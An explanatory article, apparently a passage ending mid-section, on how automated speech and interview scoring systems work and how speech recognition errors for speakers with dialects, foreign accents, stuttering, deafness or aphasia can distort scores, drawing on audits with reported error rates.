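# Automated speech and interview scoring and its errors with nonstandard speakers

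## How a spoken answer becomes a score

Automated speech scoring software turns a recording of a person talking into a number, a grade or a place in a ranking. Testing companies use it on spoken English exams, employers on job interviews, and call centres on conversations between staff and customers. Employers often use it to score one-way video interviews, in which applicants record answers to preset questions with no interviewer present. A vendor builds the system and sells it to a deployer, the organisation that uses it on people.

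Most of these systems depend on automatic speech recognition, software that turns recorded speech into text. The software makes more mistakes with some speakers than with others, and those mistakes can affect the score, depending on what the system measures. A job applicant's answer to a question about leadership can illustrate the steps: "I managed a team of ten people for three years."

### From recording to rating

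The microphone, the room and the internet connection first affect the recorded signal. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, notes that recordings of marginalised groups more often come from echoing rooms and cheap hardware. Software then separates speech from silence and, in live conversation, decides when the speaker has finished. Both steps rely on an assumption about how long a pause normally lasts. If someone needs two seconds to get a word out, the software can cut off the end of their sentence before speech recognition begins.

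A classical recogniser has two parts. Its acoustic model estimates which speech sounds a stretch of audio contains, and its language model estimates which word is likely to come next. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a language model that might assign "fence" a 5% chance of following "the dog jumped over the". Many newer recognisers combine both tasks in one neural network, but the transcript still depends on both the sounds and which words are likely. The software can also report each word's start time, end time and a confidence score.

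The next step reduces the answer to features, which are measurable properties that a scoring model can take as input. SpeechRater, the engine that the testing company ETS built for spoken English exams, used 28 features in the version described in *Do face masks introduce bias in speech technologies?* (2020). They covered fluency, pronunciation, rhythm and intonation, vocabulary, grammar and some aspects of coherence. Features of this kind are easy to inspect, but *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026) warns that they very poorly capture coherence and how well a speaker gets a message across.

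Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, gives a compact example for learners of English as a second language (L2). Five measures make up the score:

- pause ratio, the silent time divided by the total time, where a pause is a gap of at least 250 milliseconds;
- mean length of run, the number of words between one pause and the next;
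- speech rate, the number of words per second with pauses included;
- the rate of long pauses;
- recognition confidence, as a stand-in for how intelligible the speaker is.

Uehara expresses each measure as a number of standard deviations above or below the sample average, reverses the sign of pause ratio and long pauses, and takes the mean. This score had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the average fluency rating from about 80 trained raters on 130 role-plays by Asian learners, so a few timing measures can approximate human ratings fairly well for typical learners. But every measure except recognition confidence depends on silence, so a person who stutters, and whose speech stops briefly before a difficult sound, loses marks on all four. Recognition confidence lowers the mark when the recogniser has trouble with a voice, whether or not a human listener would.

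Pronunciation measures come from the recogniser too. *Goodness-of-pronunciation without phoneme time alignment* (2026) describes how this works for read-aloud tasks. Software aligns the recording with the text the speaker was meant to read and computes how probable each speech sound is at each moment. A low probability for the expected sound lowers the speaker's score. The score therefore reflects how closely the speaker matches the pronunciations in the recogniser's training recordings.

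Unusually, Uehara set the direction of each measure from earlier research and fitted nothing to human ratings. The general practice, according to *Automated Speech Scoring System Under The Lens* (2021), is to have experts score a set of answers and then use machine learning to find the combination of features that best reproduces their scores. ETS trained SpeechRater's scoring model on 500,000 answers from earlier tests. It trained the recogniser on 800 hours of speech from almost 9,000 non-native speakers with more than 100 first languages, so foreign accents were the norm for that system. Another module flagged atypical answers whose automated scores were likely to be unreliable.

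Some interview systems discard the sound once they have a transcript. The *2025 Explainability Statement* from HireVue, a large vendor of one-way interviews, describes one such system. A speech recogniser from Rev.ai transcribes each recording. A language model, which HireVue adapted from the public model RoBERTa using interview data, then turns the transcript into a list of 768 numbers that represent its meaning in context. A regression model converts those numbers into a rating on one competency, such as adaptability or problem solving. HireVue has a separate model for each of its 19 competencies.

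The models learned from human ratings. Two or three trained raters scored each answer on a five-level scale from novice to expert, with a description of typical behaviour at each level. HireVue reports an average correlation of 0.69 between machine and human ratings across 99,411 answers, which means the machine scores account for about 48% of the variation in the human ratings (0.69 squared).

HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide* lists accent and dialect among the things its interview-scoring models do not consider, because the models receive only text. Accent can still affect the score, however, because a speech recogniser produces that text. If an accent leads the recogniser to write "tin" for "ten", the scoring model receives the wrong word. The Pulitzer Center's *Are AI Hiring Tools Racist and Ableist?* (2023) describes another design, in which software compares an applicant's words with those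 of current employees whom the employer regards as successful. In that design, transcription errors harm applicants by reducing the overlap between their words and the employees' words.

HireVue's customers set the pass marks and name the score tiers (for example, top, middle and bottom), and recruiters see how each applicant compares with others for the same job. If the software detects too little content in an answer, a human reviews it. HireVue says the causes include unclear speech and microphone faults. This check catches nearly empty transcripts, but it would miss one full of plausible wrong words.

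In newer systems, a large language model does part of the scoring. Uehara also gave a DeepSeek chat model the transcripts, with information about pauses, and asked it for a single fluency score based on a fixed rubric. Combining that score with the timing measures raised the correlation from 0.76 to 0.82. Changing how the prompt described the pauses made no reliable difference. Unlike a formula that counts words, a language model may correct some transcription errors from context, such as "tin people" for "ten people", but it cannot recover a clause that the recogniser dropped.

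Other systems skip the transcript. They connect an audio encoder, a network that turns sound into numbers, to a text model, and the combined model scores the recording against a rubric. *Zero-Shot Speech LLMs for Multi-Aspect Evaluation of L2 Speech* (2026) examines this design. These systems avoid transcription errors, but accent can still affect the score because, as Uehara notes, speech encoders of this type also encode accent and first language. Uehara also cites a repeated finding that audio models score far too generously unless developers tune them for the task. Products may combine all these approaches. HireVue's newer AI Interviewer gets its transcripts from ElevenLabs, its questions and summaries from OpenAI's models, and its English-proficiency scores from Speechace, which receives both the audio and the text. According to SHRM's *The Rise of the AI Interviewers*, such products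 do not yet share a common design.

### Word error rate

The usual measure of a recogniser's mistakes is the word error rate. It compares the machine's transcript with a correct one made by a person:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the recogniser substituted, D the number it deleted, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. The recogniser might transcribe the applicant's sentence as "I manage team of tin people for three years."

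| Spoken | I | managed | a | team | of | ten | people | for | three | years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | I | manage | – | team | of | tin | people | for | three | years |
| Error | | S | D | | | S | | | | |

Two substitutions, one deletion and no insertions in ten words give a word error rate of (2 + 1 + 0) / 10 = 0.30. Because insertions also count as errors, the rate can exceed 1.

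Word error rate gives every word the same weight, but scoring models do not. In an English test with features for grammar and speaking rate, "manage" for "managed" looks like a tense error and the missing "a" like a missing article. If the sentence took four seconds, the measured rate also falls from 2.5 words per second to 2.25, although the applicant spoke no more slowly. The same transcript might not lower the score in an interview that rates leadership from the content of the answer, since the team, its size and the three years are all still recognisable. A deployer can therefore infer from a word error rate of 0.30 that the transcript contains errors, but can infer very little about the score.

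A recogniser's measured accuracy also depends on the transcript it is compared with. When an applicant who stutters says "I m- m- managed", some transcribers will write down the repetitions and others will leave them out. A recogniser that deletes the repetitions scores worse against a transcript that includes them. Lin and colleagues observe that evaluation against cleaned-up transcripts can miss how people who stutter want their speech to appear.

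### Nonstandard speakers

A nonstandard speaker is someone whose dialect, accent, fluency or voice differs from most of the speech used to build a system. The term doesn't imply a defect, and who it covers depends on the system. A Glaswegian is a nonstandard speaker for a recogniser trained on Californian recordings, but not for one trained on recordings from Glasgow. Four groups recur in the evidence, and their differences affect scoring.

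A dialect is a variety of a language with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and sounds. In African American English, for example, speakers can leave out a form of "be", as in "he a pastor". They are usually native and fluent speakers, and an accurate transcript keeps the sentence as they said it.

A foreign accent arises when the sound patterns of a person's first language carry over into a later one, even if their grammar is faultless. An accent can affect how well a speaker is understood, which a language test may legitimately assess, but it has no such relevance in an interview about problem solving.

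Disfluencies include repetitions, prolonged sounds, blocks (moments when the speaker cannot get a sound out), fillers such as "um", and restarts. Everyone produces some, but people who stutter produce them often. Their words and accent may be standard while their timing is not, so measures of pausing and speaking rate matter a great deal for them.

People who have been deaf from an early age learn to talk while hearing little or nothing of their own voice. Their pitch, rhythm and consonants can differ from those of hearing people, in ways that vary from person to person. Many deaf people sign, and some do not use their voices at all. A better speech recogniser would not help those who don't speak. They need an accommodation, which is a change in how a person is assessed that removes a barrier caused by disability. One person may belong to several of these groups.

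Training data is the most direct reason why recognisers fail on such speakers. A recogniser learns to match sounds to words from recorded examples, and it does this less reliably when it has few examples. Lin and colleagues report that standard collections favour fluent speech and prestigious varieties, contain little stuttering or other atypical speech, and often lack the information about speakers that would reveal the gap. Ordinary pronunciations can cause errors in the applicant's sentence. Many people from the American South pronounce "ten" and "tin" alike, and many speakers of African American English, along with many people who learned English later in life, drop or weaken the final "d" of "managed". A recogniser trained on few examples of either pronunciation may write down the word whose usual pronunciation is closest.

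Word prediction can add errors by favouring common phrasing over what the speaker said. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a phrase, and is roughly the number of continuations to which the model gives a reasonable probability at each point. Koenecke and colleagues ran two phrases through GPT-2, a public language model, and found a perplexity of 305 for the dialect form "he a pastor" and 67 for the standard "he's a pastor". When the audio is ambiguous, a recogniser with similar probabilities will tend to transcribe "he's". Similarly, a model of fluent text tends to overcorrect the speech of people who stutter by removing repeated words, because it gives them a low probability.

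Koenecke and colleagues traced the extra errors with dialect in their recordings to the acoustic models. They found no overall disadvantage in the language models, which predict words, so better text data alone would probably have done little for those speakers.

### Transcript, score and decision

Studies of these systems tend to examine one of three things: whether the transcript is worse for some speakers, whether the score is biased against them, or whether the decision about them changes. A finding on one does not settle the others. As the applicant's sentence showed, a poor transcript may not change the score. The score can also be biased when the transcript is perfect, for instance if the recogniser gets every word right for a person who stutters but the pause measures still lower the score. *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*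 (Booth, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) similarly distinguishes between the features, predictions and decisions of an automated interview, with separate tests for each.

In psychological testing, a construct is the quality that a test is meant to measure, such as problem solving or intelligibility. A score can mismeasure its construct by including something irrelevant, which Booth and colleagues call contamination, or by leaving out something relevant, which they call deficiency. Pauses are part of the construct in a test of spoken fluency, at least for language learners, but they contaminate a score for problem solving. Lin and colleagues discuss interview systems that predict how hireable a candidate is from cues such as pauses and intonation. Some of these systems advise candidates to "speak more fluently". Employers already penalise disfluent speakers, so a model that predicts employers'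 preferences more accurately will reproduce that penalty more closely.

Measurement bias is a difference in scores between people who are equal on the construct but belong to different groups. For two groups A and B, and for every level c of the construct, an unbiased score satisfies

E[score | c, A] = E[score | c, B],

where E stands for the average. The condition "equal on the construct" carries the weight. If one group of test takers has studied English for two years longer than another, its higher average is no sign of bias, and an equal average might be.

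Nobody can observe a construct directly, so developers use human ratings in its place. If raters mark down an accent, the model learns to do the same, and comparing its scores with theirs shows close agreement and no bias. Many reassuring results have this weakness. Booth and colleagues recommend trained raters, a diverse panel and checks on how far the raters agree. These steps reduce the problem, but agreement among raters doesn't prove fairness, because they may share a prejudice.

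A biased score changes a decision when it moves someone across the cut-off. Suppose transcription errors lower a speaker's score by three points and the pass mark is 60. An applicant who would have scored 75 still passes and one who would have scored 50 still fails, but one who would have scored 62 now fails. If the employer instead interviews only the top ten candidates, the effect depends on how close the other candidates' scores are, and in a large pool a three-point loss may lower an applicant's rank by dozens of places.

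The impact ratio is a group's pass rate divided by the highest group's pass rate. If 100 of 200 applicants without a foreign accent pass, and 14 of 40 applicants with a foreign accent pass, the rates are 0.50 and 0.35, and the impact ratio for applicants with a foreign accent is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a convention in American employment law, a ratio below 0.80 can count as evidence that a selection procedure disadvantages a group.

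The ratio needs only pass counts and group membership, so it is much easier to compute than measurement bias but much less informative about causes. Booth and colleagues learned more by computing it twice. They recorded 511 students in mock video interviews, trained a model on human ratings of how hireable each one seemed, and selected the top tenth by the model's predictions. The selection rates were 0.11 for women and 0.08 for men, a ratio of about 0.7. When they selected by the human ratings instead, both rates were 0.10 and the ratio was 1, so the gap arose somewhere between the ratings and the predictions. Without the second calculation, the gap could just as well have come from the human ratings.

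Validating a score means gathering evidence that it supports the way it is used, for the people it is used on. An overall figure can hide poor scoring of a small group. For example, a system might score 1,000 applicants, ten of whom stutter, and its scores might correlate at 0.69 with expert ratings. If the scores of those ten applicants were random, with the same average and spread as everyone else's, the correlation for the whole pool would fall only to about 0.68.

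## Audits of speech recognition across dialects and accents

To audit a speech recogniser, researchers run recordings of several groups of speakers through it and compare the groups' word error rates. In the best-known audit, from 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested the commercial recognisers of Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews that linguists had recorded with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The Black speakers came from Washington, DC, Rochester in New York State, and Princeville, a rural community in North Carolina. The white speakers came from two places in California.

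The team cut the interviews into snippets averaging 17 seconds and matched them on the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length, which left 2,141 from each group. Across the five systems, the average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft's system was the most accurate, with rates of 0.27 and 0.15, and Apple's was the least accurate, with 0.45 and 0.23. Black men had the highest rate, 0.41, compared with 0.30 for Black women.

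Transcripts were close to useless far more often for Black speakers, with an error rate above 0.5 in 23% of their snippets, compared with 1.6% of those from white speakers. This difference may matter more to a scoring system than the difference in averages, because a model can often interpret an answer with a few wrong words but not one in which half the words are wrong.

### Pronunciation and grammar

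African American English differs from mainstream American English in pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary, any of which could cause the extra errors. To separate these possible causes, Koenecke and colleagues searched the transcripts for identical phrases of five to eight words, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. They found 206 matched phrases. Since the text is the same for both speakers, a gap caused by the language model should disappear on these phrases, but error rates still averaged 0.19 for Black speakers and 0.10 for white speakers. The remaining difference was in the sound, which the acoustic model handles. Vocabulary also explained little of the gap, since 98 to 99% of the words each group used appeared somewhere in the systems' output.

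The test shows that differences in sound are enough to double the error rate. It shows much less about grammar, because it included only phrases that a white speaker had also said, which excludes most sentences with dialect grammar. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, compared a feature of pronunciation with a feature of grammar in 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers. The first was the shortening of final consonant clusters ("tes'" for "test"), and the second was the missing "is" or "are" in sentences like "she happy". Across five recognisers, the missing verb raised an utterance's error rate more than the shortened cluster, which mostly caused errors in the word it occurred in and had little effect on the rest. When a speaker used both, the two effects added up but did not multiply.

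Grammar therefore affects word error rate more than the 2020 result suggested, but its effect on a speaker's score is less clear. If a recogniser writes "she's happy" for "she happy", the error count rises but the meaning stays the same.

Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, looked more closely at pronunciation. Their 16 speakers were all long-term residents of the Pacific Northwest, four from each of four groups: African American, white, Mexican American (ChicanX in the paper) and Yakama, a Native American people. Everyone read words from a list inside the same frame, "write ... today", so grammar could not differ. Scott and colleagues presented the audit in May 2026, but they had tested the systems in 2022. The word error rates, in per cent, were:

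| Speakers | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 9 | 24 | 26 | 21 | 20 |
| White | 7 | 14 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| ChicanX | 13 | 24 | 21 | 35 | 23 |
| Yakama | 12 | 24 | 23 | 23 | 21 |

IBM's recogniser had the same error rate for African American and white speakers but a much higher one for ChicanX speakers, while Google's had its highest error rate for African American speakers. The choice of recogniser therefore determines which applicants get the most errors. With four people in a group, though, one unusual voice can shift the group's error rate substantially.

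The team also calculated a phonetic error rate, which applies the word error formula to single speech sounds. Linguists had written down the sounds each speaker produced. For every word in the machine's transcript, the team looked up the usual pronunciation in a regional dictionary and counted the sounds that differed from the linguists' record. If the recogniser writes "cot" for "caught", the whole word is wrong, but only one of its three sounds is. The phonetic error rates were 42 to 54% lower than the word error rates, depending on the system. Scott and colleagues take this as a sign that most mistakes sound close to what the speaker said, and they blame two vowel patterns in particular: keeping "cot" and "caught" distinct, and pronouncing "pin" and "pen" alike.

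The evidence for that explanation is thin. A wrong word usually shares some sounds with the right one, so the phonetic error rate will be lower than the word error rate whatever the cause. The paper also gives no phonetic error rate by group. Apple's recogniser made 1,854 errors with the African American speakers, and at most 13 of them coincided with either vowel pattern or with a shortened consonant cluster. The audit gives better evidence of a gap when everyone reads the same words than of which sounds cause it.

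Training data is still the most likely root cause, and retraining experiments support this. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) reports one such experiment on matched phrases. Before retraining, the error rate was 2.1% for African American English and 1.2% for mainstream English. Further training on African American English lowered the first rate to 1.8% and raised the second to 1.3%, reducing the relative gap from 75% to 38.5%.

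### Foreign accents

People who learned a language later in life may combine an accent with hesitation, grammatical mistakes and a smaller vocabulary, and recognisers can have trouble with all of these. Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026), in *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, tested nine recognisers from Google, Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI on Dutch and Flemish speech. For most systems, language proficiency and severe motor speech impairment affected the error rate more than demographic or regional factors did, though they tested only one man with such an impairment. Google's Chirp 2 had the highest error rate on his recordings, despite having the lowest on the others.

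The non-native adults in this study were mostly beginners, and none was above intermediate level, so the result may not hold for an engineer who has worked in Dutch for 20 years and still has an accent. The recognisers' error rates were roughly 6 to 15 percentage points lower for non-native speakers of Flemish than for non-native speakers of Dutch, although the two groups had similar proficiency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that differences in the speakers, sentence length or content may explain the gap.

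Comparisons of successive versions of some products, including Microsoft's systems in June 2024 and July 2025, show that updates do not always reduce errors or the gaps between groups of speakers. An employer that tested a recogniser before buying it cannot assume that the results still hold after an update.

*Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* (2026) compares how well software and people transcribe accented English. Apple's Siri and Google Assistant transcribed speech from people with several first languages, and five human experts transcribed one set of it, 40 answers from the TOEFL exam by speakers of Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Spanish. The assistants' accuracy varied by the speaker's first language, but the experts' did not. This suggests that the gaps come from the software rather than from some accents being harder for everyone to understand, although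 with only 40 answers across four languages, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in the experts' accuracy.

In a preliminary Dutch comparison, *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech*, Huisman, Popa and colleagues (2026) found that automatic recognisers did about as well as native listeners, and sometimes better, on the speech of children, older adults and Flemish speakers.

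### Whether the gaps have narrowed

Newer speech recognisers have not consistently narrowed the gaps between accents, although developers often expect larger models and more data to close them. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of accented English. In each set, they measured the gap in error rate between a standard American or southern British accent and the accent with the highest error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank significantly over time in only two sets. In one of these, which covers accents of the British Isles, it grew again with the latest releases.

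Developers' technical reports for these systems describe 61 evaluations, only 12 of which take any account of accent. Switching products can also greatly increase errors for some speakers. On one dataset, the error rate for speakers with a Nkore accent, from Uganda, was 65 percentage points higher with Meta's MMS than with a version of OpenAI's Whisper released earlier. MMS was designed to cover more than a thousand languages, so this comparison doesn't measure general progress, but a deployer could make the same switch.

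None of the eight sets contains African American English. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine openly available recognisers on about 26,000 recordings of Americans who had all read from the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate on every one. The table puts two of these recognisers beside the earlier audits, with error rates in per cent:

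| Test | Black speakers | White speakers | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues, interviews | 35 | 19 | 16 | 1.8 |
| Koenecke and colleagues, identical phrases | 19 | 10 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Scott and colleagues, word lists | 20 | 15 | 5 | 1.3 |
| Ginjala and colleagues, Whisper-large-v3 | 10.3 | 9.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Ginjala and colleagues, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 3.0 |

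The table does not show a trend, because the audits used different kinds of speech and reading aloud is easier to transcribe than conversation. The last two rows are directly comparable. Whisper's error rates for the two groups are nearly equal, but both are higher than Qwen's. An employer that chose by the ratio alone would pick Whisper and get less accurate transcripts of Black applicants.

Absolute and relative gaps can also move in opposite directions. On the same recordings, wav2vec 2.0, a 2020 design, had an error rate of 41.6% for Black speakers, 1.58 times the rate of the group with the fewest errors, a gap of about 15 points. Qwen's gap is under 6 points, but its ratio is 3. In a 200-word answer, Qwen would make about 17 errors for a Black speaker and 6 for a white speaker. A scoring model works from the words in the transcript, so the absolute gap is the better guide to possible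 harm, and by that measure the best recent systems are an improvement.

Many recent recognisers use a large language model to produce the transcript, which raised the worry that a bias toward standard written English would widen the racial gap. Ginjala and colleagues found no such effect, but they did find that Whisper-large-v3 invents text. On 511 recordings of Indian-accented English, its error rate was 19.0%, compared with 13.2% for the smaller Whisper-medium, and about half of its errors were inserted words. It turned advice to "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens", which reads as a normal answer.

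Models that take in speech directly and reply to it also show a gap between accents. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports that gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of spoken questions correctly when the speaker had a General American accent and 88.1% when the speaker had a Mandarin accent. For gemini-3.1-flash-live, the figures were 94.6% and 89.8%. Both models gave wrong answers almost twice as often to the Mandarin-accented speakers. These figures measure the accuracy of answers, not transcripts, so they are not comparable with word error rates.

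Overall error rates can also hide errors in the words that matter most. In Together AI's *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026), 15 models got an average of 39% of spoken street names wrong, with an 18% accuracy gap between people whose primary language was English and other speakers. The company, which sells AI services, reports that retraining on fewer than 1,000 synthetic samples cut these errors by up to 60%. Models may make similar errors with the names of employers and universities in interviews.

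### Recording conditions

One project recorded all the Black speakers in the 2020 audit and another recorded all the white speakers, so any difference in microphones, rooms or interviewing style would look like a difference between races. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov called this "confounding by provenance" in the title of a 2024 paper, which Scott and colleagues cite on the role of audio quality. Some details of the 2020 data support this concern. The Princeville interviews, which had the highest error rates, were on cassette tape. Human transcribers marked something as unintelligible in 16% of the snippets from Black speakers' interviews and 11% of those from white speakers' interviews.

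The identical-phrase test does not rule out differences in recording equipment, because it controls only for the words spoken. A comparison among the Black speakers is more useful. Interviewers in Washington and Rochester both used digital equipment in 2016, yet the median error rate was 0.31 in Washington and 0.20 in Rochester. Rochester's rate was close to those of the two Californian sites, 0.18 and 0.15. Washington speakers used almost twice as many dialect features per word as Rochester speakers. Dialect explains this pattern better than equipment does, although only 13 of the speakers came from Rochester.

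Later studies control better for differences in recording conditions. Scott and colleagues drew all their speakers from one region and one project with consistent recording, and still found a gap, though a smaller one. Mojarad and Tang compared utterances within a single collection, so a difference between collections cannot explain their result. Every speaker in Ginjala and colleagues' test recorded the same sentences, but on mobile devices, whose quality may differ between groups. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) describes 129 hours of role-played service calls in 14 English accents, recorded under comparable conditions. Even models with low average error showed a large gap between the accents they recognized best and worst. Recording conditions may have inflated the 2020 figures, but they are unlikely to account for the whole gap.

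Poor audio can also widen a gap that is small in good conditions. When Ginjala and colleagues added moderate background noise, Qwen's error rate for Indian-accented speech rose from 7.8% to 11.3%, while the rate for Canadian speech fell slightly. Inserting silence into the recordings more than quadrupled the error rate of a small Whisper model for African accents and barely changed it for Canadian ones. An audit with clean recordings can therefore understate the errors in recordings that applicants make at home. These errors affect applicants the same way whether an accent or a cheap microphone caused them, but the remedies differ because more varied training data will not fix problems such as room echo.

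### Speakers' own experience

*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in Atlanta, on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson about the voice technology they use. Of these, 53.5% reported feeling excluded on cultural, ethnic or racial grounds. When the software failed, 82.8% repeated themselves and 49.8% stopped using it. The participants were volunteers, and the survey had no comparison group of mainstream speakers, who also have to repeat themselves at times. The percentages therefore describe these communities' experience but don't show how much of it is due to dialect.

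In the interviews, some participants knew that the software was at fault and blamed themselves anyway. "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language," said one from Atlanta. A participant from the Gulf Coast said of talking to Siri, "I put on my white voice when I use it." This also bears on the argument about recording conditions, because if a person gets better results on the same phone by changing how they speak, the phone is not the cause. This is one person's account, but a study could test the idea by recording bidialectal speakers in both varieties on one microphone.

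Repeating and rephrasing help only people who can see that the software has misheard them. An applicant who never sees the transcript cannot correct it, and its errors may also influence a human reader's opinion of the applicant. In an experiment with 207 Americans, *Lost in Transcription* (2026) found that errors in subtitles lowered viewers' ratings of the speaker and of the content. Error rates varied widely between products. For one of the accented talks, the word error rate was 0.13 with Adobe's software and 0.39 with Google Meet's.

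## Audits with people who stutter, have aphasia or are deaf

Disability can raise a recogniser's error rate far more than dialect does. In the 2020 audit, commercial systems made about twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white speakers. In a later audit, they made ten times as many errors with deaf and hard of hearing speakers as with hearing speakers. The causes differ too. Deaf speech may be unlike anything in the training data, while stuttering disrupts timing more than pronunciation. Aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, can make people search for words, take long pauses and restart sentences.

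### Deaf and hard of hearing speakers

Zhao, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Automatic Speech Recognition System Performance*, ran 850 recordings of 24 deaf or hard of hearing people and nine hearing people through recognisers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The average word error rate was 52.6% for the deaf or hard of hearing speakers and 5.0% for the hearing speakers. A legal complaint against Intuit and HireVue cites this result. All the recordings came from one laboratory at the University of Memphis, so differences in equipment are less likely to explain the gap than in the 2020 audit.

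The error rate varied greatly among the deaf and hard of hearing speakers:

| Deaf and hard of hearing speakers | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| High intelligibility | 9.5% |
| Medium intelligibility | 46.6% |
| Low intelligibility | 85.9% |
| Lost hearing after learning to talk | 37.1% |
| Lost hearing before learning to talk | 80.5% |
| Communicate by speech only | 19.7% |
| Communicate by speech and sign | 51.5% |
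| Communicate mainly by sign | 70.2% |

An employer therefore cannot predict much from knowing that an applicant is deaf. Zhao and colleagues consider the 9.5% error rate comparable to that of hearing speakers, but at 85.9% a scoring model has almost no usable input.

Sending the recording to a human reviewer may not solve the problem either. According to *Towards more robust speech interactions for deaf and hard of hearing users*, human listeners, like software, often fail to understand deaf speech. A reviewer would probably help the middle group most, since people can partly understand these speakers and the recognisers got nearly half of their speech wrong. *EvolveCaptions* (2025) reports that state-of-the-art recognisers, which are newer than the systems in this audit, still struggle with deaf and hard of hearing speakers.

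### Stuttering

In *Lost in Transcription* (2024), a different paper from the subtitle experiment of the same title above, Mujtaba, Mahapatra and colleagues tested six recognisers in March 2024 on 1,373 utterances. The recordings, about two hours of speech, came from FluencyBank, a public collection of recordings of people who stutter. The average word error rate was 28.1%, compared with 10.5% for the same words without the disfluencies. OpenAI's Whisper had the lowest rate on the stuttered recordings, 12.1%, and IBM's system the highest, 47.6%. Rev.ai, which supplies transcripts to HireVue, had a rate of 26.3%.

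A speech synthesiser produced the fluent versions, so some of the gap may reflect the difference between a home or clinic recording and a clean artificial voice. The second experiment avoids this problem by starting from audiobook recordings and adding one type of disfluency at a time. Without the added disfluencies, the six systems had average error rates between 5 and 10%.

| Disfluency added | Average of six systems | Whisper |
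|---|---|---|
| Prolonged sound | 47% | 32% |
| Filler ("uh", "um") | 39% | 41% |
| Repeated word | 36% | 23% |
| Repeated phrase | 23% | 12% |
| Block between words | 20% | 7% |
| Block within a word | 17% | 4% |

The rows for repeated words, repeated phrases and fillers should be read with care, because the audit compared every transcript with a version that left the disfluencies out. A recogniser that correctly transcribes "how are are you" is therefore counted as inserting one word into a three-word sentence, an error rate of 33%. In a separate experiment, reported in *What the Filler?*, Wepner, Eckert and colleagues (2025) gave the same disfluent utterances to nine recognisers and 54 people, and both had less trouble with fillers than with other disfluencies.

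Blocks (here, silences of one to three seconds) had little effect on the error rates of five of the six systems, but IBM's rose to 72% with blocks between words and 68% with blocks inside words. The paper gives no reason, but a recogniser would produce similar error rates if it treated a long silence as the end of the recording and missed everything after it.

The high rate for prolonged sounds may arise because the team made them by stretching a sound to between five and 25 times its length. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, found that prolongations were the easiest type of stutter for recognisers to handle in real speech. The sound lasts longer but stays the same, so the software can still match it to the right word. Recognisers had the most trouble with repeated parts of syllables and repetitions that span several syllables. When someone said "bur- bureaucratic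 stuff", the model that was otherwise best at recovering the intended words wrote "your bureaucratic self".

The 2024 experiment with added disfluencies had no repetitions of single sounds, which are typical of stuttering and cause some of the worst errors. Sridhar and Wu, who both stutter, tested Whisper on these repetitions directly in *J-j-j-just Stutter* (2025). They transcribed 2,621 three-second podcast clips by hand and compared two versions of the model. The newer one, large-v3, had an error rate of 23% on fluent clips and 42% on stuttered ones. The older one had almost the same rate on fluent clips but 49% on stuttered ones, so the update mainly reduced errors on stuttered speech. Sound repetitions remained the hardest type of stuttering to transcribe. The short clips gave the models little context, which probably raised all of these rates.

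Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki tested eleven openly available models on FluencyBank, and the results do not show a clear improvement over 2024. NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2 had the lowest error rate against the intended words, at 13.9%, and Whisper large-v3 had 16.1%. These figures are not directly comparable with Whisper's 12.1% in the earlier audit, because the two studies selected different recordings and prepared the text differently.

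A language model's ability to handle a faulty transcript depends on the type of disfluency. *VocalBench-DF* (2025) tested systems that pass a recogniser's transcript to a language model, which then answers. The systems kept 96 to 100% of their normal score with severe repetition of whole words, but only 63 to 81% with severe repetition of the first sound of words. A repeated word is easy to ignore, but a repeated sound can make the recogniser write a different word.

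### Pauses, cut-offs and invented text

Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, compared how well recognisers from Amazon, AssemblyAI, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Rev AI transcribed 321 people with aphasia and 216 people without it. The participants retold stories and described pictures in recorded interviews. The team collected the transcripts in October 2023, so the error rates describe systems that vendors have since updated or replaced.

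Every system's error rate was 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia than for those without it. Rev AI was the most accurate, with error rates of 12% for speakers with aphasia and 6% for the others. Microsoft was the least accurate, with 17% and 9%. Average error rates ranged from 11.7% for anomic aphasia, the mildest type, to 30.5% for global aphasia, the most severe.

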